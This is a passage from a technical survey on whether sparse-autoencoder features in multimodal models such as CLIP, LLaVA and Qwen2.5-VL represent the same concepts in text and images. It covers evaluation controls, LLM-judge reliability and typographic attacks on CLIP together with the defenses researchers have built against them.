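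A feature that passes this control may still represent different things in text and images. The invented feature from earlier, which tracked dogs in captions and lawns in pictures, fired on 95 of 1,000 captions and 90 of 1,000 images. Of those 90 images, 25 showed dogs. If the captions of all 25 activate the feature, it fires on both members of 25 pairs. Shuffling the captions would leave about 8.6 such pairs. The overlap is almost three times what chance predicts because dogs and lawns often appear together.

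A stricter control shuffles captions only among images of the same kind of scene. Suppose a set has 80 photographs of lawns, and 20 of them show a dog that the caption mentions. The lawn-and-dog feature fires on all 80 images and on 20 captions, so it overlaps on 20 pairs however the captions are arranged. A feature that tracks dogs in both modalities fires on 20 images and on their captions, so shuffling reduces its overlap from 20 pairs to about 5. To use this control, the analyst has to guess which kind of scene might be responsible for the overlap and have labels for it.

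### What captions leave out

Captions mention only a little of what a picture shows. *SPARC* (2025), a paper on aligning SAE features across models and modalities, reproduces a COCO caption that doesn't name the animal in the picture: "White and orange fur lays on a white blanket." A feature for that animal could correctly fire on the picture but not on the caption, and the pair would count as evidence that the feature isn't shared.

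This limits how high a correlation can be. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of images, and captions mention it in a fraction $r$ of those cases and never otherwise. A feature that detects the concept perfectly in both modalities, always at the same strength, then has a correlation of

$$c_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-p)}{1-pr}}.$$

In the earlier example, grass appeared in 30% of images and 5% of captions, so $p = 0.3$ and $r = 1/6$. A perfect grass feature would have a correlation of only 0.35. The lawn-and-dog feature, which is not a shared feature, has a correlation of 0.20. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject both features, and a cutoff of 0.15 would accept both.

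Using all five COCO captions helps. If each caption independently had a 1 in 6 chance of mentioning the grass, at least one would mention it for 60% of the grassy images, and the limit would rise from 0.35 to 0.71. The real improvement is probably smaller, because people describing the same photograph tend to leave out the same things.

The analyst can also start from the captions that activate a feature and calculate what share of their images activate it too. This is useful because captions seldom mention things that are absent from the picture, though they often omit things that are in it. The grass feature fires on 100% of the images whose captions activate it, compared with 30% of all images. The lawn-and-dog feature fires on 25 of 95, or 26%, compared with 9% of all images. The comparison is necessary because a feature that fires on every image would also reach 100%.

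Lee and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation may identify matching features less accurately when the pairs are noisy or only loosely related. Kaushik and colleagues propose a score for single features that needs no pairs. They collect all the images and texts that activate a feature, and use a separate encoder to measure the similarity of each image to each text. The score is the average similarity, weighted by the product of the two activations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on one image, 1 on a second image and 2 on one text, and the images' similarities to the text are 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. The weights are 6 and 2, so the score is (6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.25.

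With this score, a picture of a lawn can count as similar to any caption about grass, even if its own caption doesn't mention grass. But the result depends on the other encoder. If that encoder also places lawns close to dogs, the lawn-and-dog feature's score will be too high.

### How far apart the directions are

Once an analyst has found an image feature and a text feature that fire together, they can check whether the model uses the same direction for both. The cosine distance is

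$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

This distance was 0.42 for the baseball features that Lee and colleagues found in CLIP, even though their correlation was 0.67. Two features for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees. Both pairs come from SAEs trained on COCO embeddings, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active per input. Even highly correlated pairs were still clearly apart in both base-size and larger versions of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2.

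The baseball features' distance of 0.42 corresponds to a cosine of 0.58, which is far higher than unrelated directions would have. CLIP's base model has 512-dimensional embeddings, and two random directions in a space of that size nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

Training noise is too small to explain this distance for common features, but it could explain all of the distance for two rare ones. Across the whole dictionary, the retraining test of Papadimitriou and colleagues implies an average distance of 0.84 between two runs. A direct control would be to train two SAEs on the same image embeddings, match their features by correlation, and measure the distance between the matched directions.

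The distance also doesn't show how the two directions differ. Suppose the image and text directions for baseball have an identical baseball component, but each also has a component that marks its modality. If the two markers are perpendicular to each other and to the baseball component, and each makes up 42% of its direction's squared length, the distance is 0.42. The model would then represent baseball the same way in both modalities and add a modality marker. An analyst could test this by removing the direction between the average image and the average text from both features, then measuring the distance again.

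Lee and colleagues also prove that at least one concept must have a different direction in each modality if images and their texts do not have identical embeddings. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, which is not true of real captions. If a picture contains a dog and grass in equal strength, along perpendicular directions, and its caption mentions only the dog, the cosine between the two embeddings is 0.71 even if both concepts have identical directions in text and images. The measured distances are therefore better evidence of different directions than the proof is.

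### Using a direction to tell images from text

The modality-classifier test checks whether a feature's direction distinguishes images from text. Dhimoïla and colleagues run it on equal numbers of image and text embeddings. They subtract the overall average from each embedding, then compute its dot product with the feature's direction. For a direction that should indicate images, the test predicts "image" if the result is above zero and "text" otherwise. An accuracy of 0.5 means the direction carries no modality information that a single threshold can detect.

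For example, suppose four images have dot products of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and four texts have 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The test classifies two images and two texts correctly, so the accuracy is 0.5. If every image's dot product were 0.4 higher and every text's were 0.4 lower, the accuracy would be 1.

The test uses every embedding, including the great majority on which a sparse feature does not fire, so its result can disagree with the modality score. Dhimoïla and colleagues report an odd case in their standard SAEs, where a significant number of one-modality features had directions pointing towards the opposite modality.

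An accuracy near 1 doesn't show that a direction mainly represents modality. In CLIP, the average COCO image and the average COCO text are 0.82 apart. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.25 to the line between these averages (an angle of about 75 degrees), images and texts are 0.82 × 0.25 ≈ 0.2 apart on average. If the dot products within each modality follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the classifier is right about 98% of the time. Yet only 6% of the direction's squared length lies along the line between the averages, and the rest could represent a concept common to both modalities.

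An accuracy near 0.5 doesn't prove that a feature represents a shared concept either. Under the same assumptions, a typical random direction in CLIP's space has an accuracy of about 0.64, although it represents nothing in particular. The test can support the claim that a direction is neutral between modalities, but showing that it represents a concept requires examining the inputs that activate the feature.

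Dhimoïla and colleagues combine the results into one score per dictionary, an average over features weighted by each feature's energy. A one-modality feature's score is its accuracy at predicting its own modality. A feature active in both modalities scores 1 if its accuracy is 0.5, and less the further its accuracy is from 0.5 in either direction, so an accuracy of 0.6 scores 0.8. The average was between 0.84 and 0.90 for standard SAEs on six dual encoders, so the features' directions mostly agree with the labels that the modality score assigns. Rare features get little weight in the average, so it is weak evidence about them.

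### Which features connect images and captions

Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that pairs of one-modality features can connect images to captions, while Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that features active in both modalities do most of the work. The ratio $\rho$, which Dhimoïla and colleagues define from the bridge matrix, compares the two contributions:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ or } j \text{ bimodal}} B_{ij}}{\sum_{i \text{ and } j \text{ unimodal}} B_{ij}}.$$

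"Bimodal" again means a modality score between 0.05 and 0.95. If $\rho$ is above 1, more of the similarity between images and captions involves a bimodal feature than comes from two unimodal ones. In the example with dogs and beaches, the bimodal dog feature contributes 1.5 and the two unimodal beach features together contribute 1.2, so $\rho$ is $1.5/1.2 = 1.25$.

For standard SAEs, $\rho$ ranged from 0.33 for the base version of CLIP to 8.7 for the large version of OpenCLIP. In the CLIP dictionary, links between unimodal features contributed three times as much as all the others, as Papadimitriou and colleagues would expect, while the OpenCLIP dictionary fits the opposite view. The value of $\rho$ also changes with the design of the dictionary.

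However, 1 is not a neutral value for $\rho$, because a link counts towards the numerator if either of its features is bimodal. If half the features in a dictionary are bimodal, three quarters of all entries involve at least one of them, so $\rho$ would be 3 even if every entry were the same size. The entries are also raw products, so a bimodal feature that fires on most inputs can raise $\rho$ without responding to anything specific to an image-caption pair. Recalculating $\rho$ with shuffled captions would show how large this effect is.

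$\rho$ also depends on the cutoff. Suppose the beach feature for images also fires weakly on a few captions, which gives it a modality score of 0.94. It now counts as bimodal, so its link with the beach feature for text moves to the numerator. The denominator falls to zero and $\rho$ becomes infinite, although the features have hardly changed. A real dictionary has thousands of features, so no single one has this much influence, but a group of heavily used features just inside the cutoff could move $\rho$ from below 1 to above 1.

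## Whether the feature stands for the same thing in text and in images

Captioned photographs make it hard to tell what a feature represents, because the analyst doesn't control what appears in them. With a matched concept set, the analyst chooses the concepts, collects photographs and sentences for each one, and checks which concepts activate the feature in each modality.

### Comparing responses concept by concept

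For each concept $c$, let $r_{\text{img}}(c)$ be the fraction of its photographs on which the feature fires, and $r_{\text{txt}}(c)$ the fraction of its sentences. Over all concepts, these rates form two response profiles, one for images and one for text. Selectivity compares the best concept $c^*$, which has the highest rate, with the average of the others:

$$s_{\text{img}} = \frac{r_{\text{img}}(c^*)}{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq c^*} r_{\text{img}}(c)},$$

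where $C$ is the number of concepts. The formula for text is the same, with $r_{\text{txt}}$ in place of $r_{\text{img}}$. The analyst then calculates the correlation between the two profiles across concepts.

In an invented set of 50 concepts, with equal numbers of photographs and sentences, a dog feature fires on 80% of dog photographs and 2% of other photographs, and on 40% of dog sentences and 1% of other sentences. It fires twice as often on photographs as on sentences, so its modality score by firing frequency is 0.67. But its selectivity for dogs, the ratio of its firing rate on dogs to its rate on other concepts, is 40 in both modalities. Its firing rates across the 50 concepts also have a correlation of 1 between modalities, because every text rate is exactly half the image rate. The feature represents dogs in both modalities but is less sensitive to text. A monitor that relied on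 it would therefore miss 60% of dog sentences but only 20% of dog photographs.

The lawn-and-dog feature from earlier gives a different result on the same set:

| Feature | Dog photos | Lawn photos | Other photos | Dog sentences | Lawn sentences | Other sentences | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80% | 2% | 2% | 40% | 1% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Lawn-and-dog | 25% | 80% | 2% | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0.26 |

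The lawn-and-dog feature is also highly selective in both modalities, but for lawns in images (32) and dogs in text (40). An analyst who measured only its selectivity for dogs would get 40 for text and 7 for images, and might mistake it for a slightly noisy dog feature.

Selectivity is misleading for broad concepts. If a feature fires on 80% of photographs of ten different animals, its selectivity for any one of them is only 4.9, even if it responds to the same ten animals in text and its profile correlation is 1. If dogs are the only animals in the set, the same feature will have a selectivity of 40 for dogs and look just like a dog feature. The set therefore needs close neighbours of each concept, such as wolves and cats for dogs.

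One strong peak can dominate the correlation, so it is worth also calculating it without the peak concept. Suppose the dog feature also fires on 20% of wolf photographs and on 10% of sentences about hot dogs. The correlation is still 0.95, because both profiles peak at dogs. Over the other 49 concepts, it is −0.02, so the feature's weaker responses don't match across modalities.

If every dog in the set of photographs is on a lawn, a lawn feature will fire on those photographs, so the set should include dogs indoors and lawns without dogs. The analyst should leave out photographs that contain the concept's written name, since a feature may respond to the word.

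Small sets give very uncertain results. If a feature fires on 8 of 20 sentences about a concept, its rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Even if the 1% rate for other concepts were exact, the selectivity for text could be anywhere between 19 and 64.

Neuroscientists have used a small version of this design on people. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes experiments in which Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons while presenting three pictures of a person and the person's written and spoken name. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to both her written and spoken name. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg and not significantly to anything else.

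### Matched concepts in LLaVA and CLIP

The experiment on LLaVA 1.5 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* comes close to using a matched concept set. For the text side, the researchers asked the model to define a concept, with questions such as "What is a clock?", and recorded the active features. For the image side, they showed it a picture of the same class and asked for a description without naming the class. They reported the overlap between the top 1% of features from each side.

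The image-side features came from the model's written response, not from the image patches. If LLaVA answers that the picture shows a clock, a feature that responds only to the word "clock" will be active on both sides, so the overlap is weak evidence that any feature responds to clocks in pictures. A comparison with mismatched classes would also help, because features that are active in any description would overlap just as much between a picture of a clock and the question "What is a dog?"

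*Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies a simpler test to a dual encoder whose own features are sparse, so no separate SAE is needed. The researchers ran a vocabulary of 98,619 words and 80,000 images through the model, and compared the words and images that activated each feature most. For most features the words described the images well, so the top words could serve as names for the visual concepts. The top images for the dog and cat features also included pictures of written text. Single words are a limited test, though, because they can't show whether a feature responds to "bank" as a river bank or as a business.

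### Comparing descriptions of the strongest examples

A matched concept set covers only the concepts the analyst thought to include. To label a whole dictionary, researchers can instead compare written descriptions of the images and texts that most strongly activate each feature, as Lanza and colleagues did for LLaVA-NeXT.

Liao, Yang and Wei did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained dictionaries of 114,688 features on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. Their procedure has four steps:

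1. For each feature, collect ten images and ten texts that activate it strongly. Hide everything except the patches or tokens on which the feature fires and their immediate neighbours.
2. Have one model describe each masked image in words, and another describe each masked text.
3. Have a language model reduce the ten image descriptions to one short phrase, and do the same for the ten text descriptions. If it finds nothing in common, it answers "no common characteristic".
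4. Have the same language model score the agreement between the two phrases from 0 to 1.

A feature is "identified" if it gets a phrase for at least one modality, and "multimodal" if it gets one for both. A multimodal feature is "consistent" if its agreement score is above zero. In the ordinary dictionary for layer 5, 77% of identified features were multimodal, but only 29% of those were consistent, or 23% of all identified features.

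Liao and colleagues also trained a structured dictionary. Its training groups image patches that belong together and encourages each feature to fire within a single group. The last column below is the product of the two before it:

| Layer | Dictionary | Multimodal, share of identified | Consistent, share of multimodal | Consistent, share of identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ordinary | 77.2% | 29.4% | 22.7% |
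| 5 | Structured | 72.1% | 33.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 77.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| 10 | Structured | 48.2% | 36.6% | 17.6% |
| 15 | Ordinary | 68.1% | 32.2% | 21.9% |
| 15 | Structured | 40.4% | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| 20 | Ordinary | 65.6% | 30.8% | 20.2% |
| 20 | Structured | 54.9% | 31.9% | 17.5% |

At every layer, a larger share of multimodal features are consistent in the structured dictionary than in the ordinary one, which Liao and colleagues present as better alignment between vision and language. But at layers 10, 15 and 20, consistent features make up a smaller share of all identified features in the structured dictionary. At layer 10, it has 176 consistent features per 1,000 identified, compared with 252 in the ordinary dictionary, and 306 inconsistent multimodal features, compared with 518. The consistency rate is higher because the inconsistent features fall by a larger proportion.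 The structured dictionary would therefore suit someone who wants to trust a given multimodal feature, but except at layer 5, the ordinary one would be better for getting as many shared features as possible.

In both dictionaries, about two thirds or more of the multimodal features have image and text descriptions that don't match at all. For one feature in the structured dictionary, the images show pugs, while the text examples share the word "umpire". For another, the images show city skylines with text on them, while the sentences are about Pomeranians.

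Such a feature may represent two unrelated things, or its text description may reflect only weak responses. The procedure ranks texts only against other texts, so a feature gets a text description even if it responds much more strongly to images. If the pug feature reached 20 on pugs and only 0.5 on "umpire", the word might be little more than noise. Reporting how strongly the feature responds to each example, next to the descriptions, would help tell the two cases apart.

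Part of the mismatch may also arise because a feature's images seem to have less in common with one another than its texts do. Liao and colleagues used SigLIP2 embeddings to measure how similar a feature's strongest examples were to one another. For multimodal features in the ordinary dictionary at layer 5, the score was 0.51 for images and 0.87 for text. These scores aren't fully comparable, because short captions in the same style may resemble each other whatever they describe.

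### How far to trust the judging model

The standard for consistency is lenient. The judging model's instructions give a score of 1.0 to "dog species" and "dog", 0.7 to "dog" and "dog tongue", and 0.5 to "chihuahua" and "malamute". All three pairs count as consistent, so a feature that responds to chihuahuas in pictures and malamutes in text would pass, though a cutoff of 0.7 would exclude it.

The descriptions can be based on little evidence. One example in the instructions gives "human eye with expressive features" as the model answer, though only four of the ten image descriptions mention eyes or a face with wide eyes. Another four say that no description was possible, and the other two concern a giraffe's leg and straw.

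The procedure also strongly affects how many features get a description. When Liao and colleagues asked a model to summarise the examples directly, without first describing each one separately, the share of identified features at layer 5 fell from 98.8% to 66.4%. For a feature whose texts mentioned Big Ben, the direct method found nothing in common among the images, while the longer procedure described them as a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire. The longer procedure's result is clearly better, but the identification rate measures only how often a model produces a description, so a model that made up a plausible phrase for every feature would score 100%.

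Even modest errors by the judge would change the results considerably. If it wrongly rejected 10% of consistent features and wrongly accepted 10% of inconsistent ones, the observed rate of 29.4% at layer 5 would correspond to a true rate of 24%. If it wrongly accepted 20% of inconsistent ones instead, the true rate would be only 13%. The structured dictionary's gains of 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points are smaller than these differences, though they would remain if the judge made the same errors for both dictionaries.

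Shuffling the descriptions, as was done with the captions, would estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts a pair. The analyst pairs each feature's image description with the text description of another feature chosen at random, and has the judge score these mismatched pairs. A rate of 29% is much less impressive if the judge accepts 15% of the mismatched pairs than if it accepts 1%.

Another limitation is that all the texts are synthetic captions. The image collection had no suitable text, so Liao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B describe each image in one concise sentence. These captions mostly name visible objects and scenes. They contain no legal arguments, computer code or medical advice, so a feature might have a consistent meaning in captions and a different one elsewhere. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the feature to monitor ordinary conversations.

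The same model wrote the captions and described the masked images. If it uses "puppy" for every small dog, the word will appear in both the captions and the image descriptions and make them look more alike than they should. Captions written by people or by an unrelated model would reduce this risk.

Lanza and colleagues' results on LLaVA-NeXT depended heavily on the choice of data. Among the first 1,000 features of their SAE, they found 19 multimodal ones with the LLaVA-NeXT data and only nine with questions about COCO images. The number of features with any label also fell, from 743 to 603, but this explains only part of the drop in multimodal features.

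Their figures are also hard to compare with those for Qwen2.5-VL. At their cutoff of 0.8, the two descriptions matched for 53% of the features that had both, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5-VL at layer 5. But as a share of all labelled features, matches made up only 5%, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-VL, because few of their features got two descriptions. Each description also drew on the other modality, which makes matches more likely.

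### Human ratings

People can do the judging instead of a model. Rajaram and colleagues asked expert raters to examine randomly selected SAE features and neurons (single units of the model itself) from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. For each one, a rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, with text and images shown separately. The rater wrote an interpretation for each modality, or marked it as uninterpretable, and then judged whether the two interpretations matched.

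Using the whole range is better than looking at only the ten strongest examples, because a feature may respond most strongly to pugs and moderately to furniture. However, the same person wrote both interpretations and compared them. Someone who has just described the text examples as "boots" may be quicker to see boots in the pictures. Having different raters interpret the text and the images would avoid this.

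The raters found that multimodal features and multimodal neurons both became more common in later layers. The strength of this evidence depends on the sample size, which is unclear. The paper reports 25 SAE features and 50 neurons from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, "for a total of 250 features". The total would be 375 if those numbers are per layer, or 75 if they cover all layers together. A total of 250 would fit 50 neurons in each of the five layers, excluding the SAE features.

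If the true share is 40%, an estimate from 25 SAE features per layer would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two layers would have a standard error of about 14. With only five features per layer, these rise to 22 and 31 points. A small increase from one layer to the next would then mean very little, although a steady rise over five layers would be more convincing.

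The results for Qwen2.5-VL don't show the same trend. In the ordinary dictionary, the share of identified features that are consistent rises slightly from layer 5 to layer 10, then falls to its lowest value at layer 20. The two studies use different models, dictionaries and judges, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. Matching descriptions also don't establish that a feature has the same function in text and images, since text-derived directions failed to steer image descriptions in the same LLaVA-NeXT model.

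### Whether a description predicts activations

Two matching descriptions can both be wrong. A stricter test is to predict from a description where the feature will fire on new inputs, then compare the prediction with the real activations.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of neurons in LLaVA 1.5 on both images and text. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each neuron from five of the 20 image-text pairs that activated it most strongly. For another five of the 20, a segmentation model marked the image regions that fitted the explanation, and GPT-4o predicted the activation on each text token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

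The average scores were 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons, with 800 neurons of each kind. These scores are low, so the explanations capture only a small part of what the neurons respond to. For multimodal neurons, explanations based on five random pairs scored 0.175, so choosing the strongest examples added only 0.06. The image predictions were also crude, because the segmentation model marks a patch as either fitting or not, while real activations vary in strength.

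The score for a multimodal neuron is the average of one correlation for images and another for text. A score of 0.235 could come from 0.235 in both modalities, or from 0.40 for text and 0.07 for images, in which case the explanation would hardly apply to images. Judging whether a neuron or feature is shared requires reporting the two correlations separately or using the lower one as the score.

Lanza and colleagues tested their text descriptions in a similar way. Llama-3.1-70B judged which sentences a description applied to (score 0.78) and whether the highlighted words within sentences fitted it (score 0.80). These scores are close to those for SAEs on text-only models, so seeing the images did not noticeably worsen the text descriptions. But the test used only sentences, so it can't show whether the descriptions would also predict activations on images.

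The most direct test would be to write a feature's description from text alone and use it to predict the feature's activations on photographs, then do the reverse. Venhoff and colleagues came close to the first half, because their feature descriptions came from a text-only model and GPT-4o checked whether they fitted the pictures. As a baseline, for each of 1,000 images with a question and answer, they also gave the text-only Gemma model the answer as background information, followed by the question. This shows how often a fitting feature appears when the model receives text about the content instead of the image.

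### Concepts shared between separate encoders

Another approach is to test whether a feature of an image encoder has a counterpart in text-only models. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, trained SAEs on 21 encoders. Some were the image and text halves of dual encoders, and others were vision-only or text-only models.

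For feature $i$ of a model $M$, they find the feature of another model $A$ whose scores correlate with it most strongly over a set of image-caption pairs. Call this highest correlation $\rho_i^{A}$. The Comparative Sharedness of the feature with respect to two models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\Delta_i^{A,B} = S_i\left(\rho_i^{A} - \rho_i^{B}\right)\left(\rho_i^{A} + \rho_i^{B}\right),$$

where $S_i$ is the feature's total activation over the dataset. A high value means that the feature has a good match in $A$ but not in $B$. The sum in the last bracket favours features with at least one strong match. With $S_i = 100$, correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 give 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16, while correlations of 0.2 and 0 give only 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, although the difference is the same.

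To compare two groups of models, the formula uses the weakest match in the group $G$ that should share the feature, and the strongest match in the group $H$ that should not:

$$\Delta_i^{G,H} = S_i\left[\left(\min_{A \in G}\rho_i^{A}\right)^2 - \left(\max_{B \in H}\rho_i^{B}\right)^2\right].$$

If a feature has correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with two text models, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with three vision models, the result is 100 × (0.16 − 0.09) = 7. One vision model with a correlation above 0.4 would make it negative.

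Cornet and colleagues applied this to CLIP's image encoder and examined the top 1% of its features, or 81 of 8,192. In one comparison, they looked for features shared with the image encoders of other dual encoders but not with vision-only models. One of these fired on horses, skis, snowboards, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis, which look very different but are all things people ride. Others responded to different kinds of Italian food, or to elephants, zebras and giraffes alike.

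Cornet and colleagues also looked for image features with better matches in the text-only models BERT and DeBERTa, which processed the captions, than in vision-only models. The top features covered many of the same themes, including rooms of a house, types of vehicle and pets in unusual situations. They conclude that training with text gives CLIP's image encoder concepts that resemble those of language models.

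The two lists have 16 features in common, whereas two random lists of 81 would share fewer than one on average. But the rankings aren't independent. Both use the same total activation as a multiplier and exclude features with a good match in the same vision-only models, so some overlap would occur even if dual encoders and language models had nothing special in common.

Comparative Sharedness also measures something different from the other tests. Each feature belongs to an encoder that takes only one kind of input, so no feature is active on both text and images. The measure shows that two models group the contents of image-caption pairs in similar ways, which doesn't require training on both modalities. In the last layers of the large models, the average best correlation, weighted by activation, was 0.220 from CLIP's image features to CLIP's text features and 0.203 from CLIP's image features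 to BERT's features, although BERT had never trained on images. A correlation between an image feature and a text feature may therefore reflect what the photographs and captions have in common, and needn't mean that one model has linked the two.

### Eyes in prose, SVG code and ASCII art

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) tested whether features in Anthropic's Claude models respond to the same concept in different kinds of text. They used prose, ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and SVG code (instructions for drawing shapes). One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the characters that formed the eyes of an ASCII face, and on the SVG code for the circles used as the eyes of a drawn face. The researchers had removed all comments and labels that might have revealed what was drawn.

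Whether the feature activated depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but an @ sign below the first lines of an ASCII head did. In SVG code, the feature activated on the circles for the eyes when they came after the outline of the face, but not when the researchers moved them ahead of it, even though this order matters much less to someone looking at the finished picture. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths activated on the red collar after the researchers moved the lines that formed the mouth.

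Some features also affected what the model drew. The researchers gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. Steering against a feature for smiles produced a frowning face, both in code and in ASCII. Features that predicted a word such as "smile" worked better for steering the drawings than features that recognised such a word.

These examples show a feature representing the same concept in very different forms, but the researchers describe the work as preliminary and don't report how many features behave this way. More importantly for comparing text and images, SVG code and ASCII art are both text. The model reads them as tokens, so the experiment involves no image encoder and no modality gap. Researchers could still use the drawings as a matched concept set by rendering the same SVG files as pictures, showing those to the model, and checking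 whether the eye feature fires on the right patches.

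## Written words inside images

Photographs often contain writing. A picture of a dog may show the word "dog" on a kennel, a bag of food or a book cover, and many models can read it. A feature that responds only to the written word "dog" will fire on captions about dogs and on some photographs of dogs, so it can pass most of the tests described so far without responding to the animal itself.

### How a text-reading feature passes the tests

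In an invented set of 1,000 captioned photographs, 100 show a dog. The word "dog" is visible in 30 of these and in none of the other 900. A text-reading feature fires on 92% of the dog photographs with the word, 4% of those without it, and 1% of the photographs without a dog. Its overall rate on dog photographs is 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 30%. It also fires on 90% of the captions of dog photographs and 1% of the other captions.

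The feature fires on about 39 photographs and 99 captions, so its modality score by firing frequency is 0.28, well within the range from 0.05 to 0.95 that Dhimoïla and colleagues count as bimodal. If its firing on a dog photograph is independent of its firing on the caption, it fires on both members of about 27 pairs, compared with about four after shuffling the captions. Its selectivity for dogs is 30 in photographs and 90 in text. Of the 39 photographs that activate it, 30 show a dog, so a person or model describing these photographs would probably write "dog".

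An analyst with these results might conclude that the feature represents dogs in both modalities but is less sensitive to images.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs that activated it most, generated images designed to activate it, and tested which English words it responded to when rendered as pictures. One neuron fired on spiders, on photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, and on pictures of the word "spider". Another fired on the colour yellow and on pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

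Goh and colleagues call these neurons multimodal, but they studied only the image network. They use "responding to text" to mean responding to text visible in an image. The Spider-Man neuron therefore responds to different kinds of images, and its behaviour doesn't show how CLIP represents spiders in captions.

Other neurons in the same network responded to spelling. One for "-ing" fired roughly according to how many single-letter changes it would take to turn a string into "-ing", and it still worked when the text was resized or rotated.

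CLIP responds to written names, so a misleading label can fool it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance neuron that fires on piggy banks and on the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

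A successful attack shows that writing can change the model's output, but not which features cause the change. The word may activate the same feature as the object, as with the finance neuron. Or it may activate a separate text-reading feature whose direction happens to be close to the embedding of the matching caption. CLIP gives the same wrong answer in both cases.

### Separating spelling from seeing

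Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested how closely CLIP's image network connects written words with what they describe. They rendered class names such as "playground" on a white background and used the image network alone to match photographs with these pictures of words. The match was correct for 15.6% of photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes, and 10.6% from ImageNet, a collection of objects. Chance is below 0.3% for both. When CLIP's text network processed the names instead, accuracy was 37.3% and 56.7%. The image network connects written names with their meanings, but much more weakly than CLIP connects photographs with text inputs.

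CLIP could also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of a real word and 20,000 candidate text strings, it picked the right one 76.4% of the time. For random letter strings, its accuracy was 61.8%.

Materzyńska and colleagues then trained two linear projections of the 512-dimensional embedding. The 64-dimensional "learn to spell" projection is meant to keep only information about writing, and the 256-dimensional "forget to spell" projection is meant to discard that information.

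| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Classify photographs with an unrelated string written on them | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Match pictures of real words with text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match pictures of nonsense strings with text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

The information needed for reading is thus largely separable from the information needed for recognising objects. A single neuron can still respond to both an object and its written name, because it can be sensitive to two separate directions. A sparse dictionary could assign those directions to two features, one for spiders and one for the word "spider". The forget-to-spell projection loses six points on ordinary photographs, but it also discards half the dimensions, which could explain the loss even if reading and object recognition don't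 overlap.

The projections were trained only on digitally added text, but they also worked on real labels. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, CLIP identified the object in 49.4% of cases, and the forget-to-spell projection raised this to 77.2%.

### Where CLIP reads

Later studies mostly used CLIP models whose image network is a transformer. The transformer processes an image's patches together with one extra position, the class token. Components called attention heads move information from the patches to the class token, whose final vector becomes the image's embedding.

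In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) measured at which layers written words reach the class token. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph, then trained two simple classifiers at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Object accuracy improved gradually. Word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model they tested.

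They then ranked the attention heads by how much of their attention went to text. Starting from the top of the ranking, they removed a head's contribution to the class token whenever this made the model more resistant to attacks. The procedure removed at most 10.1% of the heads. It raised accuracy on the attacked training images by more than 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original images by less than one point.

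Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found text-reading heads in the last fifth of the layers without using labelled images. They sampled random directions in each head's output and measured how much the patches containing text contributed to each direction. In one large CLIP model, they diverted the attention of 15 heads away from the image patches. On RTA-100, a set of typographic attacks, this raised the share of objects the model identified from 53.4% to 76.3% and reduced the share of images for which it answered with the written word from 42.0% to 15.4%.

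Models may start processing written words in earlier layers than these results suggest. *Seeing Through Circuits*, a 2026 study of vision transformers, reports that interventions in early layers also made attacks less successful. Across its experiments, steering the pathways for text reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Hufe and colleagues' classifiers used only the class token, so the two findings are compatible if the patches already carry information about the text before the late heads move it to that token.

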